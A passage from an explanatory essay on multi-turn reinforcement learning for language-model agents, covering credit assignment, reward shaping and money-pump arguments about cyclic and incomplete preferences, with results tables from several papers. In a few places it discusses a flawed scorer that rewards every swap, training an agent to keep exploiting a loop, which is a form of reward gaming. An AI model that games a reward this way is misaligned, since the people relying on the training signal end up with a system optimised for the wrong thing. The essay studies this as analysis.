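The update then shifts the log-odds between the two replies in proportion to the difference. In the insurance example, this would compare 1.8 with 2.4 instead of 0.8 with 0.6.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 test prompts. REFUEL builds on the single-turn algorithm REBEL.

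| Method | Source of the history | Replies trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Dataset | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | Current policy | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | Dataset | Any turn, scored at the end | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | Current policy | Any turn, scored at the end | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

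Each change adds almost three points to the average, and together they add five. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so no single gap in the table is decisive. But both changes also helped with DPO and a third algorithm. Across the three algorithms, using the policy's own histories added two to four points, and training on any turn added one to six.

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70.4% at the first turn to 55.4% at the fifth, below REFUEL's 58.6%. A second experiment took the user's questions from a fixed list. On one dataset, the version of REBEL that trained on any turn but used the dataset's histories won 34% of comparisons, while REFUEL won 80%. Accounting for later turns is therefore not enough when the training histories come from the dataset.

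These experiments measure general quality. GPT-4 did not count contradictions, so the results show that training on whole conversations helps, but not that it makes recommendations more consistent.

### When the task arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that models do worse in conversations. The paper splits complete instructions into pieces and has a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then adds Taylor Swift, then Maroon 5, and only later says how many minutes each should get.

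Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given in full at once. Putting all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Over ten runs of each task, a model's good runs (its 90th percentile) were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

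The researchers found that models answer too early, guess at missing details and then keep relying on those guesses after the user has supplied the facts. This is mostly a different failure from inconsistent preferences. The user provides new information at each turn, so a good assistant should change its answer, and these models change theirs too little. Penalizing every reversal would make the problem worse. The result resembles framing dependence in one way, because the same information leads to different answers depending on how it arrives. But these tasks have better and worse answers, and the failure lowers the quality of the answer rather than making a preference unstable.

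In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. They too reject the view that the models lack the necessary ability.

Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, revealing the task in pieces lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

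They also tested which earlier replies were at fault. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages and had the model write the later replies again. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, a single replacement turned failure into success in 48% of cases. The replaced reply's distance from the end made almost no difference.

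Some of these rescues may be luck, because each conversation had about six replies to replace. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Even so, the results suggest that scoring the last reply often penalizes the wrong turn. Deleting all earlier replies doesn't solve this, because it rescued 51% of failed conversations but made 15% of successful ones fail.

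Developers can also train the early replies directly. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards a model for both accuracy and abstaining, and its trained models clearly outperformed the untrained ones. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses imitation to teach models to hold back at intermediate turns, then trains the final reply to match the one the same model would give with the full instruction. It concludes that this closes most of the gap.

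Other failures are closer to the insurance example. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 recalled that a user had a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, yet recommended other flowers also toxic to cats. After a user revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a price the user had already replaced. A grader who read the whole conversation could mark down both replies.

### Future value as the reward for one reply

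A single-turn algorithm can account for later turns if its reward does. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) reduce the multi-turn problem to a series of single-turn ones. They run complete conversations with the current policy and record, for each reply, the return from that turn onwards. They then train a model to predict this return from the history and the reply, which gives an estimate of $Q^\pi$. They run ordinary single-turn GRPO with this estimate in place of the usual reward model, and repeat the cycle with the new policy.

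The method, IterPO, rests on a classical result. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from history $s$ under policy $\pi$. If a new policy $\pi'$ chooses replies with at least as high an expected $Q^\pi$ after every history, it is at least as good over the whole conversation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[Q^\pi(s,y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s,y)\right] \text{ for every } s \;\Rightarrow\; V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \text{ for every } s$$

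Using the new policy for one turn and the old one afterwards is, by assumption, no worse than using the old policy throughout. The same argument applies at each later turn, so using the new policy for the whole conversation is also no worse. This guarantee depends on exact values of $Q^\pi$, but a fitted model makes errors, especially about replies unlike those in its data.

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games, with Qwen-2.5-7B playing both sides. The only reward is the value of the final deal, reduced by 10% for each additional turn. Their single-turn baseline also runs GRPO on every turn, but it sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, so a reply's score includes only the reward that follows immediately.

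| Game | Before training | Immediate reward only | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance negotiation | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The advantage is clearest in the alliance game and Deal or No Deal. In the other four games, the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. In several games, the trained policy learned to ask about the other side's priorities, which earns no immediate reward but can lead to a better deal.

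Both methods use the same algorithm to train on every turn, one reply at a time, but they differ in whether a reply's score includes its later consequences. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) make a similar point about recommender systems in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, where the rankings that attract the most clicks may not be the ones that keep subscribers.

An estimate of future value can reflect only what the return includes. In these games the return is the value of the deal, so a negotiator that contradicts itself gets a lower return only if the contradiction delays the deal or makes it worse.

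## What does a reward on the whole trajectory penalize?

A return on a whole conversation includes all of the agent's losses. Cyclic choices therefore reduce the return if all three trades of a money pump fit into one episode, but they are not penalized when training scores three separate prompts. The agent can still stop losing money while keeping its cyclic preferences.

### The policy gradient for a trajectory

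Let $s_h$ be everything in the conversation before the model's turn $h$, and let $y_h$ be its reply. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid s_h)\, P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$$

Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the objective $J$ is the average return, which is the sum of $P_\pi(\tau) R(\tau)$ over all trajectories. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so $\nabla J$ is the average of $R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\pi(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions drop out, because they do not depend on the model's weights:

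$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(y_h \mid s_h) \right]$$

A reply cannot change the rewards that came before it, so those rewards contribute nothing to its term on average. One can therefore replace $R(\tau)$ with $G_h$, the total reward from turn $h$ onwards, and subtract a baseline $b_h$ to reduce noise:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} (G_h - b_h)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_h \mid s_h) \right]$$

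This equals the single-turn gradient when each episode has one turn, but with several turns the weight on each reply also depends on what happens after it.

### Three swaps in one episode

Suppose an agent holds item A. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. Each swap costs 0.25, and the offers stop if the agent refuses one. The agent has the professor's cyclic preferences and accepts each offer with probability 0.9. The scorer values the three items equally and looks only at the item and money the agent has at the end.

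A full lap then returns −0.75. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the acceptance probabilities, the expected return is

$$J = -0.25\,(p_1 + p_1 p_2 + p_1 p_2 p_3)$$

which is about −0.61. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_1} = -0.25\,(1 + p_2 + p_2 p_3) \approx -0.68, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_2} = -0.25\,p_1(1 + p_3) \approx -0.43, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_3} = -0.25\,p_1 p_2 \approx -0.20$$

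All three slopes are negative, so training makes every swap less likely. The slope is steepest for the first swap because accepting it usually leads to the other two payments.

The mixed second derivative was zero for choices on separate prompts, but for the first and third choices here it is $-0.25\,p_2$, or about −0.23, because the third offer arrives only if the agent has accepted the first. The return has no term that compares the agent's preferences with one another.

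The optimal policy can still be money-pumped often, because it is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Suppose the reference model accepts each offer with probability 0.9. We can find the optimal policy by applying the earlier formula to the last offer, then working backwards and including the value of later offers at each step. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy accepts the three offers with probabilities of 0.71, 0.78 and 0.85, so it completes the lap 47% of the time, compared with 73% for the reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$, it accepts the first offer less than 1% of the time.

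The result also depends on what the scorer values. The table covers three scorers: one values the items equally, one values C at 1, B at 0.5 and A at 0, and one has the same cyclic preferences as the agent and awards one point for every swap. The agent pays 0.25 per swap in each case.

| What earns reward | Full lap | Expected return | Slope, swap 1 | Slope, swap 2 | Slope, swap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
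| Final position, items equal | −0.75 | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
| Final position, C best and A worst | −0.75 | −0.48 | −0.53 | −1.28 | −0.61 |
| Each swap, one point | +2.25 | +1.83 | +2.03 | +1.28 | +0.61 |

When C is the best item, swapping A for C gains 0.75 after the fee, but training discourages the swap at first because the agent will probably trade C away again. The slope for the first swap is $0.75\,(1 - p_2(1 + p_3))$. It turns positive once the agent is unlikely enough to accept the second swap, and training then teaches the agent to take C and keep it.

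When the scorer has the same cyclic preferences as the policy, all the slopes are positive and training reinforces the money pump. The scorer is then the one being exploited, because it gives three points for a series of swaps that ends where it began. Extending the episode does not help here, because the longer return adds up the same mistaken judgments.

### Rewards that loops cannot farm

The same difference between these cases appears in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

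Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of positions. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal gains 100. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 point each time. With no discounting and no time limit, this eventually gives more points than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the same loop loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

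Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and pays the agent for the change:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. With no discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the added rewards along a trajectory sum to the final potential minus the initial one, which is zero if the trajectory returns to its starting state.

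Klassen shows that the shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action remains the best. For the same reason, a constant added to the scores of all replies to one prompt cancels in single-turn training.

The swaps fit this pattern when the scorer evaluates the final position. Let $\Phi$ be the scorer's value for an item. The reward for a swap is the change in $\Phi$ minus the fee. Over a full lap the changes in $\Phi$ cancel, so the total reward is $-0.75$ whatever the three values are. The total is the same whether the scorer rewards each swap as it happens or gives the whole reward at the end.

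No such values exist for the scorer who gives a point for every swap. If A is worth 0, then C must be worth 1, B must be worth 2, and A must be worth 3, a contradiction. Rewards for moving between items sum to zero around every loop exactly when they are differences of one underlying value. If they are such differences, they cancel around a loop. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, all routes from one item to another give the same total, so one can pick a starting item and define the value of any other as the total reward on the way to it. Fees only lower a loop's total reward, so they cannot make it profitable. Therefore, no loop is profitable exactly when one can assign values under which no move earns more than the value it adds.

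The log-odds in the earlier three-prompt example failed the same test, and a reward model's separate scores for the three swaps can fail it too.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. An added reward that is not a difference of potentials may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Such a reward can still be harmless. A small bonus for polite replies, for instance, is usually of this kind, but it rarely gives an agent a reason to cycle through the same states. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call the converse partial because its proof relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible.

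### Ways to stop losing money

A return based on the final position thus penalizes the agent for going round the loop, but it does not specify how the agent should stop. At least four changes would end the losses, shown here for the scorer who considers all three items equal.

| Change in the policy | Return from the three offers | The same choices in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts one ranking of A, B and C | 0, −0.25 or −0.50 | Consistent |
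| Refuses every swap that costs money | 0 | Can still form a cycle |
| Never takes an item it likes less than one it has given up | −0.25 | Can still form a cycle |
| Recognizes circular offers and refuses them | 0 | Can still form a cycle |

Only the first change makes the agent's choices consistent when someone asks about each pair in a new chat. Such a chat has no fee, no record of earlier trades and no suspicious series of offers, so the other three changes do not apply.

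An agent with a consistent ranking can even earn less. If it ranks B over C and C over A by wide margins, it pays for two swaps before it stops. An agent that stops after the first swap loses 0.25. An agent that refuses all paid swaps loses nothing, and neither does one that ranks A highest, because it never trades.

Training also pushes the agent most strongly to refuse the first swap, which has the steepest slope. Once the agent refuses that swap, it rarely sees the later offers. If $p_1$ falls to 0.01 while $p_2$ and $p_3$ remain at 0.9, the slope for the second choice shrinks from −0.43 to about −0.005, so training barely changes the agent's willingness to pay for B when it holds C. Someone who gives the agent C at the start of a new episode could still sell it two swaps. Shared weights may spread the refusal to such cases, but the objective does not require this.

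An agent that refuses every paid swap loses 0.75 when C is the best item. To trade well across episodes with many items and starting points, it has to learn what each item is worth to the scorer, and its trades then follow one ranking. But they do so because the scorer has a ranking and the episodes reward each part of it, just as consistent single-turn rewards remove a cycle. An agent that trades by the scorer's ranking can still name a different item when asked for its favourite.

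### Gustafsson's defence of the money pump

The professor in the earlier example lost $60 by treating each trade as the last. Gustafsson accepts that foresight would have prevented the loss. A professor who knows the dean's plan can reason backwards from the third trade. She would accept that trade, so taking B in the second means ending up with A after paying three fees. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after the first trade.

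A cleverer dean changes the order. He first asks the professor for $20 to let her keep A and end the meeting. If she refuses, he offers her a free exchange of A for B, and if she refuses that too, a free exchange of A for C.

The professor again reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer her real choice is between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, then, her real choice is between B and A less $20. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she foresees her later choices. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump.

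One reply is that she should plan to refuse three times and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that at the last offer she would have to keep A and turn down C, although she prefers C and nothing else is at stake by then. He argues that it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice. She might say that she now cares about keeping to her plan, but he thinks a past plan gives her no reason to care once the circumstances that justified it are gone. If she changes her preferences to escape the pump, she concedes that the old ones were defective.

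His argument relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on opportunities that have passed. Someone who rejects this principle can defend the resolute professor.

Training does not settle the dispute, because it does not enforce the principle. A policy assigns probabilities to replies after each history, and the gradient raises the probability of replies that earn a higher return. Training can therefore produce an agent that refuses C in exchange for A after two earlier offers from a dean, but chooses C over A in a new chat. Gustafsson would say that one of these choices reflects a preference and the other an error. An experimenter who measures preference by counting choices would conclude that the agent's preference depends on the history.

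Gustafsson aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and for that it is enough that some possible series of offers would exploit them, however unlikely that series is. He doesn't claim that his argument predicts behaviour, and he says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful. In training, likelihood does matter, because a series of offers that rarely occurs has almost no effect on the gradient.

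### Thornley's objection

The argument against cycles is the simplest case. Expected-utility theory also requires completeness, which an agent violates if it has a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. For example, suppose someone cannot say whether an apple or an orange would be better. If she were indifferent, adding one cent to the apple would make her prefer it, but if she has a gap, she would still have no preference.

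The gap matters because, as Gustafsson explains, his arguments for the remaining axioms, including full transitivity, assume that the agent's preferences are complete, though his argument against cycles does not.

An agent with a gap in her preferences between an apple and an orange might lose money in two trades, but she might also refuse to trade, so this is a poor scheme for an exploiter. She would first swap her apple for an orange, then pay $1 to swap the orange back for an apple. She prefers neither side of either trade, so she might accept both and end up with her apple and $1 less. Gustafsson adds that a cautious agent would turn down the first trade, since it can lead to something worse than her apple and to nothing she prefers to it.

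He then uses this caution against her in what he calls the Precaution Money Pump. She holds the apple and knows that up to four offers are coming. The series ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | Her reasoning, starting from the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple, less $1 | Refusing could leave her with the apple less $2, so she accepts |
| 2 | Apple, less $2 | Refusing leads to the orange, which she cannot compare with this, so she might accept |
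| 3 | Orange | Refusing could leave her with the orange less $1, so she would accept |
| 4 | Orange, less $1 | She cannot compare this with the apple, so she might accept |

She pays $1 at the start, although refusing all four offers would have left her with the apple and all her money.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid all of this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After refusing the orange, she will not take the orange less $1. After refusing to pay $1 for her apple, she will not pay $2 for it. She can therefore safely refuse all four offers.

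Thornley also argues that the rule never makes such an agent act against her preferences, provided she looks ahead and moves on from a choice only if she can still reach at least one outcome that is no worse than anything she is turning down. The rule permits that outcome when she gets there, so it could conflict with her preferences only if she preferred a forbidden outcome to every permitted one. But a forbidden outcome is worse than something she has turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive, every permitted outcome would then be worse than that same thing, and the rule would forbid them all. This is a contradiction, because the rule permits at least one.

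The proof therefore does not cover cycles. When the agent has swapped A for C and is then offered B, it prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B and has given up A. The rule saves the agent money by making it act against its preference, as resolute choice does.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, under which an agent follows her plan unless she prefers not to. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. At the fourth offer, the free orange is gone and the agent does not prefer her apple to the orange less $1, so he sees nothing irrational in taking the orange at that price.

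This is a reasonable answer about what rationality requires, but it doesn't show that an agent will lose money. Thornley asks whether capable AI systems will have complete preferences, and Thornley's argument needs only that they can follow the rule without ending up worse off. Thornley has the better argument on this narrower question. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, disagrees, but without giving an argument. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour, not to describe how it decides.

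### Do incomplete preferences waste opportunities?

Another reply is that an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses but misses gains. *Why Not Subagents*, by John Wentworth and a co-author, describes two friends who share a pizza and trade it only if both agree. One likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The other likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others.

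One friend vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and the other vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni, which would be better for both. The essay's solution is a contract made before any offers arrive. Each friend gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract therefore replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. The essay concludes that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to complete them.

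The conclusion depends on the friends judging each offer by itself, with no thought for the next one, even though they think ahead when they write the contract. The essay acknowledges this mismatch. If the friends know that pepperoni will follow anchovy, they can accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. In this example, they then have no incentive to fill the gap.

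The essay defends the mismatch by noting that someone else might do the planning, such as a designer or the training algorithm. A model trained on returns is close to this case. A return is a single number, so any two trajectories are either ranked or tied, and there is never a gap. If the apple and the orange get equal returns, the apple less $1 must get a lower return than the orange. Each episode that offers this choice then pushes the agent towards preferring the orange, where it previously had a gap. With small differences in return, or a large $\beta$, the push may be too weak to matter.

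### Who would do the exploiting?

Bales examines the argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility because they could otherwise be exploited. Its premises are that developers will work hard to make systems capable, and that this work will also remove exploitable preferences. He thinks the benefits of removing them are smaller than they look.

A preference cycle does no harm until someone exploits it. To do that, they have to know about the cycle, want to profit from it and be able to supply the right goods in the right order. Someone in that position can usually find an easier way to take the agent's money, such as lying or trading on better information, and those methods can also work on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

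Consistency also has drawbacks. Working toward it leaves less effort for other things, such as understanding financial markets. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, no computer can maximize its expected utility exactly, though approximations may be feasible. And an AI system with cyclic preferences might have reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to trade C for A, which the original system considers worse.

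Bales argues that agents with exploitable preferences can survive competition, and cites company boards as evidence. Boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the cycle in Condorcet's paradox, yet companies with such boards survive in highly competitive markets. The example is only suggestive, because a board may rarely face three options that split its members in the way a cycle requires. The companies' survival therefore does not show that an actual cycle would do them little harm.

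Bales settles on the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. He adds in a note that, under current methods, this pressure acts in the training environment, so we should expect the systems to resemble expected-utility maximizers most closely in similar environments. This fits the swap example, in which the gradient for each choice is proportional to how often the agent reaches that choice.

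An agent can also incur losses without anyone exploiting it. Suppose an agent maintaining a company's database prefers format A to B when it thinks about speed, B to C when it thinks about storage, and C to A when it thinks about compatibility. It could keep converting the files from one format to the next until its computing budget runs out. Bales acknowledges such cases but thinks they justify only immunity to sequences that arise naturally. An adversary could search for any weakness, including ones that ordinary work never reveals.

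According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent would repair its own preferences only if it could detect the inconsistency, expected losses large enough to deserve attention, wanted to become coherent because of those losses, and could change itself. The page concludes that a pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

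Training removes some of these obstacles, because the algorithm adjusts the agent's weights after every episode in which it takes losses, whether or not the agent notices its cycle or knows how to change itself. But the losses must still occur during training, which depends on the environments developers build, and the return must count them as losses. AI Impacts mentions an agent that reacts to a money pump by concluding that losing money is good, since it amounts to a series of good exchanges. The scorer who gives a point for every swap makes the same inference and trains the agent to keep swapping.

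## Does the training of AI agents supply that penalty in practice?

A return discourages a preference cycle only if the cycle lowers that return during training. In 2026, developers train agents largely on tasks such as coding, searching and shopping, where repeatedly returning to the same state wastes steps and can make the agent fail. These tasks seldom include anyone who offers the agent a series of losing trades, and the reward usually covers a single run.

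### Several attempts, one score each

A typical training step begins with one task, such as buying a particular pair of shoes in a simulated online shop. The model attempts the task several times, often eight, from the same starting point. In each attempt, it takes one turn per search or click and sees the result before the next turn. At the end, a program scores the attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, and GRPO compares this score with the average across all attempts at the task.

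If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.58. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *VETTA* that the simplest use of GRPO for agents applies an attempt's advantage to every turn in it. Training therefore makes a wrong click in a successful attempt more likely and a sensible click in a failed attempt less likely.

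This makes it hard to tell which of two conflicting choices was at fault. The earlier database agent, for example, prefers one file format for speed and another for storage. In a 50-step attempt, it converts the files from A to B at step 5 and back to A at step 30, then runs out of steps and fails. Training makes all 50 steps less probable, including both conversions. The score doesn't indicate whether the agent should have kept A or switched to B for good.

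Averaging over many attempts can separate good choices from bad ones, but slowly. Suppose the double conversion lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 800 attempts with the detour and 800 without it. If the agent finishes in time despite the detour, training can make both conversions more likely. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the detour has no effect on the update.

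### Discounting as a fee on every step

Developers can penalize detours by discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. *ProCredit* (2026) calls the result a "length tax" and explains that a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn. A three-step loop reduces the value of a final reward of 1 to 0.86 with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, but only to 0.985 with $\gamma = 0.995$.

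*IterResearch* (2025), which describes a method for training search agents, compares two successful attempts, one of 5 steps and one of 20. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.995$, an early step in the shorter attempt earns 7.8% more than the same step in the longer one. Discounting made attempts 5.7% shorter on average.

The length penalty works like the $20 that the dean charged for each exchange of contracts. A loop that ends where it began lowers the agent's return, even without a separate charge for swapping. But the penalty is the same for useful and useless steps, and it is small unless the loop is long or $\gamma$ is well below 1.

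### Credit for individual steps

Finer methods estimate how much credit each step deserves. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which adds a second comparison to GRPO's. It starts with GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, $A^E$, except that the divisor $F$ can be the standard deviation or 1. It then finds states that occur more than once in the group, such as the same page of search results, and collects the actions the agent took in each. For each action, it computes the discounted return from that step onwards, subtracts the average of these returns for the same state, and divides by $F$ again to get a step advantage $A^S$. The update uses the sum $A^E + \omega A^S$, and Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

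Their example has two attempts that reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the other, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $F = 1$ and the purchase one step after the agent opens the right item, the numbers are:

| Click on the results page | Return from that click | Step advantage | Attempt's advantage | Total |
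|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GiGPO ranks the three clicks correctly, but it still makes clicking the wrong item more probable, because that click belongs to the only attempt that succeeded. A larger group can correct this. If seven other attempts go straight to the right item, the wrong click has a step advantage of −0.08 and the right one +0.01. Plain GRPO would make no update, because all eight attempts succeeded.

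With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, GiGPO achieved a 90.2% success rate in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated shop, GiGPO achieved 75.2% and GRPO 66.1%. GiGPO's extra calculation added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

The repeated states also show that training reduces circular behaviour. Early in a run on ALFWorld, 5.6% of the groups of matching states had at least 50 members. Because there were only eight attempts, at least one must have returned to the same state repeatedly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to invalid actions and repetitive loops. By iteration 75, the share had fallen to 3.1%. By iteration 140, most groups had between six and eight members, which suggests that the eight attempts were following much the same route.

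However, returning to the same room is different from having cyclic preferences. In the earlier swap example, the agent holds a different item at each of its three choices, so GiGPO would put them in three different groups. It would learn from what each swap led to without comparing the choices with each other. The matching also ignores how the agent reached a state, so a choice that contradicts an earlier one can land in the same group as the same choice made for the first time.

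The method needs states that match exactly, which are hard to find in complex environments. In a free conversation, for example, two attempts would rarely arrive at the same words. If no states match, the method reduces to GRPO.

An alternative is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each point in an attempt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, use one to give each action its own credit even when the only reward comes at the end. The credit builds on the quantity

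$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic gives the database agent a 70% chance of success before it converts the files to B, 50% afterwards and 68% once it has converted them back. With no discounting, $\delta$ is −0.20 for the first conversion and +0.18 for the second, so the blame falls on the first.

These differences cancel around a loop, just as the potentials in reward shaping do, except for the two points lost to wasted time. But the critic learns its predictions from the same final scores, so it can locate the fault only after training on enough attempts to learn that converting to B was a mistake.

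### What multi-turn training improves

Better credit assignment should produce better individual decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' gains come from better individual decisions. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on four kinds of task: crossing an icy grid with holes, writing code over several rounds, calling software tools and querying databases.

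They then varied how many turns the agent could take. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts. "Fixed" means ordinary GRPO with the full number of turns, and "varied" means GRPO with a randomly chosen turn limit for each task.

| Task (full number of turns) | Untrained, quarter of turns | Fixed, quarter | Varied, quarter | Untrained, all turns | Fixed, all | Varied, all |
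|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice grid (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Code (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool calls (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

Ordinary training helped on every task when the agent had all its turns, but on none when it had only a quarter of them. To find out why, the researchers placed the trained and untrained models in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They could score these actions reliably in two tasks, using the exact value of each move in the ice task and the share of tests each piece of code passed in the coding task. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations in the ice task and 46.8% in the coding task, and their average quality was slightly lower than that of the untrained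 model's actions.

The result reversed when the researchers inserted a mistake just before the decision. The trained model then chose better in 65.7% of cases on the ice and 67.3% in coding. When it continued from the mistake, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the ice, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. In coding, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%. The training had mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes.

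Zhu and colleagues did not test for inconsistent preferences, but their result suggests how an agent could keep them. If a choice is easy to undo, an agent that converts files to the wrong format and then converts them back can still earn the full reward. It has learned to repair the damage without learning to make the first choice well. An agent trained this way is less safe when a choice can't be undone, such as deleting data or sending a payment.

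Varying the number of turns increases the penalty for mistakes, since a short limit leaves no time to recover. This improved results when few turns were allowed and did not worsen them when many were. GiGPO with a fixed limit also helped on the ice grid, where it reached 38.4% with a quarter of the turns. On tool calls it reached only 3.4%, hardly better than the untrained model.

### Tasks without an exploiter

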